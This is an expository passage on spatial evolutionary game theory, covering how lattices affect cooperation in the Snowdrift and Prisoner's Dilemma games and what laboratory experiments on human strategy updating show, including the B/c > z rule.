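The Snowdrift game takes its name from two drivers stuck on opposite sides of a snowdrift. Each would prefer the other to shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay there. Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, give yeast as a biological example. Some yeast cells secrete an enzyme that releases food, which neighbouring cells can eat without producing any enzyme. A cell surrounded by non-producers may still do better by making the enzyme than by starving.

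Suppose a clear road is worth B to each driver and shovelling costs c, which they split if both help. The difficulty of the dilemma is then r = c/(2B − c). With the payoff for mutual cooperation scaled to 1, a driver who leaves the shovelling to the other gets T = 1 + r, and the one who shovels alone gets S = 1 − r. In a well-mixed population, a fraction 1 − r of players cooperate.

Cooperators already survive without spatial structure, and in 2004 Hauert and Doebeli found that a lattice often reduces their numbers. For small r the lattice had more cooperators than a well-mixed population, but for moderate r it had fewer, and for large r cooperators died out. According to Roca and colleagues, the lattice switches from helping cooperators to harming them at about T = 1.15 with eight neighbours and the replicator rule. The lattice therefore helped only if a clear road was worth more than about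 four times the cost of clearing it.

Hauert and Doebeli explained this by the shape of the clusters. In the Snowdrift game a player does better by doing the opposite of its neighbours, so cooperators form thin branches, which border many defectors, instead of compact blocks. Interactive simulations on the EvoLudo website illustrate this, starting with a broad stripe of cooperators bounded by defectors. In both games the cooperators first expand and the edge becomes ragged, which lets defectors in. Small compact clusters then break away in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while in the Snowdrift game branches grow outwards as defectors reduce the original stripe to a skeleton.

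Earlier work seemed to contradict the result. In 1996, Killingback and Doebeli found that space favoured the cooperative strategy in the same game, which they called Hawk–Dove. Roca and colleagues attribute the conflict to the copying rule, because the 1996 model used imitate-the-best, under which the lattice helps cooperation up to about T = 1.7. In 2005, Sysi-Aho and colleagues had players choose best replies instead, and found that the lattice raised cooperation at some temptations and lowered it at others. This pattern also differed from the 2004 result.

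Roca and colleagues also question the explanation by cluster shape. Nowak and May's weak dilemma lies on the border between the two games, where the payoffs and equilibria change gradually, so nothing there would cause a sudden change from compact clusters to thin branches. Roca and colleagues' simulations confirm that, under any one rule, space affects games on either side of the border in much the same way.

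This argument does not rule out a gradual change further from the border, where cooperating with a defector yields a high payoff, and the simulations on EvoLudo show different shapes in the two games. But it counts against Doebeli and Hauert's claim that the harmful effect is robust to changes in the update rule. The effect persists under rules with some randomness in copying, but not under imitate-the-best.

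### What a fragile result can establish

How much this sensitivity matters depends on what a model is for. One working example is enough to show that something is possible. A single simulation in which cooperation survives without memory, reputation or punishment refutes the claim that cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma always requires one of them, even if the result depends on delicate settings. The textbook's run at b = 1.3 is a better example for this purpose than the famous one at b = 1.85, because it uses an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma and gives cooperators no bonus from playing themselves.

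A claim about a tendency has to be tested over a range of cases, and the result can depend on which range is chosen. Axelrod made 5, 3, 1 and 0 the standard payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma. On the scale used here, they become T = 2 and S = −0.5, and Hauert found that defectors take over at these values even under imitate-the-best. Spatial structure can therefore support cooperation in many Prisoner's Dilemmas but not in the most familiar one. The best-supported tendency concerns the Stag Hunt, where lattices with triangles helped cooperators under every imitation rule in the 2008 survey, though only weakly under some.

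Predicting how a particular population will behave requires still more, because the game, network and copying rule must all be right. In their review, Roca and colleagues consider it implausible that general laws will cover a wide range of practical cases, and they want each problem modelled closely. They add that physicists are used to treating such details as unimportant, and warn that extending a conclusion from one model to another is very risky in this field. They see some hope in models where the network evolves, because many of the networks researchers can invent may never occur in nature.

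Others put more weight on what the models have in common. Hauert and Szabó argue that spatial structure, repeated play, reputation and voluntary participation all work through assortment, meaning that cooperators meet other cooperators more often than they would by chance. In *Spatial effects in social dilemmas*, Hauert (2006) accepts that the size of the spatial effect depends on the copying rule, but still finds that, in general, space benefits cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma over a limited range and often harms it in the Snowdrift game.

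Doebeli and Hauert connect assortment with kin selection, and their argument leads to the same condition as death-birth updating under weak selection, B/c > z. Assortment is the mechanism in both death-birth updating and pairwise imitation, but the thresholds differ. With four neighbours, the condition requires B/c to exceed 4, whereas pairwise imitation at K = 0.1 required a ratio of about 48 on the same lattice.

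Part of the difference arises because cooperators also compete with the neighbours they help, and how much they compete depends on the copying rule. Doebeli and Hauert cite fig wasps, in which intense local competition can prevent cooperation even where kin selection could be strong. A biologist can therefore use assortment to decide what to measure in a new case, but would still need to work out the result from how often cooperators meet each other and how much they compete with those they help.

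A modeller who tries to match a population closely can often find a copying rule that reproduces whatever level of cooperation the population shows, if there are enough rules to choose from. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for the model unless researchers have separately observed how individuals in that population change their behaviour.

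## What experiments with people show

Laboratory experiments let researchers directly observe how people change strategy. For *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues put 400 biology students into groups of 16. Each group played on a virtual four-by-four lattice with joined edges, so everyone had four neighbours. In each round, students chose one move to play against all four neighbours, then saw what those neighbours had done and earned.

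Mutual cooperation paid each player 30 cents and mutual defection 10 cents. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 40 cents and the cooperator nothing. These payoffs correspond to a donation game with B/c = 3. In 15 groups the students kept the same neighbours for all 25 rounds, while in the other ten the computer reshuffled everyone's position each round.

About 70 per cent of the students cooperated in the first round, whether or not they had fixed neighbours. Cooperation then declined similarly in both conditions, and no stable clusters of cooperators formed.

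### How closely people copied

At first, 62 per cent of choices agreed with imitate-the-best, but with only two moves, a random choice would agree half the time. Traulsen and colleagues therefore modelled the students as choosing at random in some rounds and imitating the best in the rest. The fitted rate of random choice fell from 76 per cent at the start to about 30 per cent by the last round. Simulations with these rates reproduced the decline in cooperation, and keeping neighbours fixed made almost no difference to the simulated results.

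A more direct measure comes from students whose four neighbours had all made the same move as they had, so they had nobody different to copy. These cooperators switched to defection 28 per cent of the time, and these defectors switched to cooperation 25 per cent of the time. The first figure is based on only 45 cases and the second on 1,400.

Simulated cooperation does not survive nearly this much randomness. A player who picks a move at random changes strategy half the time, so a switching rate of 25 per cent corresponds to choosing at random in half of all rounds. In Nowak and May's model at b = 1.85, random choice in 5 per cent of rounds nearly eliminated cooperation. Under death-birth updating with weak selection, random choice half the time raises the B/c required for cooperation on a large lattice with four neighbours from 4 to about 13.

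The students also responded only loosely to payoffs. On the fitted curve, a student copied a neighbour 62 per cent of the time if the neighbour had earned 40 cents more, and 38 per cent of the time if the neighbour had earned 40 cents less. If payoffs are rescaled so that mutual cooperation earns 1 more than mutual defection, the noise K is about 4. In simulations on the square lattice at b = 1.03, cooperators died out once K exceeded 1.151. The comparison is approximate, because the students' curve is for copying the best-paid neighbour with the opposite strategy, not a random neighbour.

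Less noise might not have rescued cooperation, though. Even under error-free imitate-the-best, a two-by-two block of cooperators grows only if B/c is above 4.

Grujić, Röhl and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (2012) and found another reason to doubt that the students imitated the best. The highest scorer in view was nearly always a defector, so anyone who defected for any reason appeared to be imitating. When they reshuffled the students' positions in the data, agreement with imitate-the-best fell only slightly, although the difference was statistically significant.

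The researchers then simulated three rules fitted to the data, including on larger lattices. Fixed neighbours promoted cooperation only under the imitate-the-best rule, and only when the random choices were removed.

### Larger groups

Because a four-by-four lattice leaves little room for clusters, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, recruited 169 students for a 13-by-13 lattice where each player had eight neighbours. They followed Nowak and May's model as closely as they could. Mutual cooperation paid 7 cents, a defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and all other outcomes paid nothing, so the temptation to defect, b, was 1.43. At that value, the model's imitate-the-best rule lets cooperators advance along straight fronts, and a group of defectors that starts from a single one never grows beyond nine.

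Among students with fixed neighbours, cooperation started above 50 per cent and fell within about 25 rounds to a low, fairly steady level. The same students then played 60 rounds with reshuffled neighbours, and about 20 per cent cooperated throughout. When they returned to fixed neighbours, cooperation began at 32 per cent and soon fell to about the same level as before. In simulations of imitate-the-best on a lattice of this size, cooperation ended either at zero or close to 100 per cent, depending on the starting state, and never settled at the level seen in the experiment.

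Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, used payoffs in the same proportions with 1,229 school students. They placed 625 on a 25-by-25 lattice with four neighbours each, and the other 604 on a network where each had between 2 and 16. Many simulations had suggested that such an uneven network would be especially good for cooperation. Cooperation followed nearly identical curves in the two groups, falling quickly from about 60 to 40 per cent and then slowly to around 30 per cent. Students with many neighbours cooperated about as often as those with few.

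Other experiments also found that the shape of the network mattered little. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) had groups of 24 people play public goods games on five networks, ranging from separate cliques to a random graph. Average contributions did not differ significantly between the networks.

The Stag Hunt is a harder case for the theory, because triangles helped simulated cooperators there under every imitation rule in the survey by Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez. In *Coordination on Networks*, Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013) had people play it on a network with many triangles and on a random one. Groups on the network with many triangles did not reach the efficient outcome more often than groups on the random one. The players did not simply choose the best reply to their neighbours' moves, and simulations agreed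 with the experiment once Antonioni and colleagues used the update rule the players had followed.

### What people respond to

In the 169-player experiment, students seemed to react to how many neighbours had cooperated and to their own last move. Students who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. In the second run with fixed neighbours, their chance of cooperating again was above one half when at least three of their eight neighbours had cooperated. Students who had just defected seldom cooperated, and were slightly less likely to do so if more neighbours had cooperated. Grujić and colleagues call this pattern "moody conditional cooperation".

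Not everyone behaved this way. In the second run, 91 students were moody conditional cooperators, 69 defected always or mostly, and nine cooperated always or mostly. A model with these three types reproduced both the level of cooperation and the spread of earnings, but a model in which everyone followed the average rule did not reproduce the spread.

Some of the apparent randomness in people's choices may be deliberate. Someone surrounded by cooperators may defect to exploit them, and someone surrounded by defectors may cooperate in the hope that they will start cooperating too. Either move looks like an error in a model where players can only copy their neighbours.

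It is less clear how much moody conditional cooperation depends on keeping the same neighbours. In the 169-player experiment, the pattern changed when neighbours were reshuffled, as expected if students were rewarding and punishing particular people. Among the 400 biology students, the pattern was much the same with fixed and changing neighbours. Experience may explain the difference, since the 169 students had played with fixed neighbours before the reshuffling began, while the biology students played only one version.

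Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2014) compared three lattice experiments in *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*. They found support for moody conditional cooperation in all three, but no significant evidence for imitate-the-best or pairwise comparison. In the 1,229-player experiment, payoff differences between neighbours likewise did not predict a student's next move.

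If people respond to moves and ignore payoffs, the structure of a network should have little effect on cooperation. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) simulated a mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators, and found the same level of cooperation on very different networks as in a well-mixed population. The prediction came before the 1,229-player results were published, so their agreement with it is more persuasive than the agreement of a model fitted afterwards. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) later gave a different explanation of the same results, in which people balance self-interest with conformity to a norm.

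However, people do not ignore payoffs completely. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, compared groups that could see their neighbours' earnings with groups that saw only their moves. Overall cooperation was similar, but players who could see earnings were more likely to switch when a neighbour with the opposite strategy had earned much more. This result is probably less certain than the statistical tests suggest, because they treat each decision as independent even though players in a group influence each other.

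### When the benefit exceeds the number of neighbours

In theory, networks help cooperation only under certain conditions, so an experiment can find no effect because its payoffs don't meet them. Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) tested the rule B/c > z in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*. They arranged people on a ring, each with z neighbours, where cooperating meant paying a cost c per neighbour to give each one a benefit B.

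In the first experiment, 109 people at Yale played 50 rounds with two neighbours each and B/c = 6. Cooperation stayed high with fixed neighbours but declined when the computer reshuffled positions every round.

The second experiment recruited 1,163 people online and set the number of neighbours (z) and B/c each to 2, 4 or 6, which gave nine combinations. Each session had about 24 players and lasted 15 rounds. In the three combinations where B/c exceeded z, taken together, cooperation levelled off in the second half of the session. In the other six it kept falling, and the combinations where B/c equalled z did no better than those where B/c was lower. Reshuffling neighbours made cooperation decline even when B/c exceeded z.

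Rand and colleagues also saw the clusters that the theory predicts. When B/c exceeded z, cooperators had more cooperating neighbours than defectors did, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators spontaneously defected 5.1 per cent of the time, compared with 14.1 per cent in the other combinations. The high rate among the biology students may therefore have been partly a response to payoffs that made cooperation unrewarding.

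### Why cooperation failed elsewhere

Most of the earlier experiments did not meet the condition. For games other than the donation game, Rand and colleagues use an equivalent ratio, which in the weak dilemma is (b + 1)/(b − 1), or 5.67 at b = 1.43. This is too low for the 169-player experiment, in which each player had eight neighbours.

But B/c > z is the rule for a large population, and many laboratory groups are small. The exact condition for N players, (N − 2)/(N/z − 2), is stricter. The table applies it to the experiments, using typical group sizes where these varied:

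| Experiment | Players per group | Neighbours z | B/c or equivalent | Ratio required | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7 | declined |
| Grujić and colleagues, 2010 | 169 | 8 | 5.67 | 8.7 | declined |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 625 | 4 | 5.67 | 4.04 | declined |
| Rand and colleagues, Yale | about 8 | 2 | 6 | about 3 | stable |
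| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 2 | 4 and 6 | 2.2 | levelled off |
| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | levelled off |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 16 | 4 | 5 | 7 | declined |

The correction for group size matters most for Grujić and Lenaerts's experiment. They chose B/c = 5 with four neighbours to satisfy the rule that B/c must exceed the number of neighbours, and expected 45 to 60 per cent cooperation. Instead, cooperation fell from 50 per cent to between 30 and 40 per cent, and defectors earned significantly more than cooperators. They concluded that the rule may need revision. However, the exact condition for groups of 16 requires a ratio of 7, so their result does not contradict it.

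The lattice of 625 students is the real exception, because cooperation declined there even though it met the exact condition. Rand and colleagues reply that this experiment ran only once on each network, and that school students may have experimented more than older players. The single run carries limited weight as an objection, because cooperation declined on both networks and a lattice of that size contains many separate neighbourhoods. More experimentation could explain the result. If players choose at random in 10 per cent of rounds, and so switch spontaneously in 5 per cent, the required ratio on a large square lattice rises to 5.6, almost exactly the ratio in this experiment. Slightly more switching would have raised the requirement above the experiment's ratio.

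But this explanation makes the rule harder to test. If people experiment less when cooperation is going well, their rate of experimenting is partly a result of the outcome it is supposed to explain. A fair test would need to measure or control that rate separately.

Reciprocity could also explain the success of the rule on rings. People with fixed neighbours can reward cooperation and punish defection, and reshuffling prevents this as well as breaking up clusters. Rand and colleagues point out that players in the failed combinations also had fixed neighbours, so repeated play alone was not enough. They also found that the effect remained after controlling for B/c. But reciprocity probably works better with fewer neighbours, because a player who defects to punish one neighbour also harms all the others. The experiments do not separate this advantage from the effect of clustering.

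They suggest another reason why the rule might fit people who are not simple imitators. People might keep cooperating as long as they earn no less than they would if everybody defected, and when B/c exceeds z, a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour earns more than that. This cannot be the whole explanation, because cooperators in the weak dilemma never earn less than they would if everybody defected, yet cooperation declined in both of the large experiments that used it.

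### Self-interaction and timing

Players in these lattice experiments all chose at the same time, so the results do not show how asynchronous updating would affect people. No one played against their own strategy either, and Grujić, Röhl and colleagues note that allowing self-interaction might have changed their simulated results.

Experimenters could add self-interaction by paying each player for one extra game against their own move. For the biology students, this would have added 30 cents per round for cooperating and 10 cents for defecting. Under death-birth updating in a large population with four neighbours, the extra game lowers the benefit-to-cost ratio (B/c) required for cooperation from 4 to 2.5, which is below the students' ratio of 3. With eight neighbours, it raises the limit on b to 1.571, which is above the 1.43 used in the 169-player experiment.

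Cooperation could rise in such an experiment because of the payment from the extra game rather than the lattice. Cooperating in four games cost the biology students 40 cents a round, and the extra game would have returned 20 cents of that whatever their neighbours did. The groups with reshuffled neighbours would therefore need the same payment, so that any remaining difference in cooperation could be attributed to fixed neighbours.
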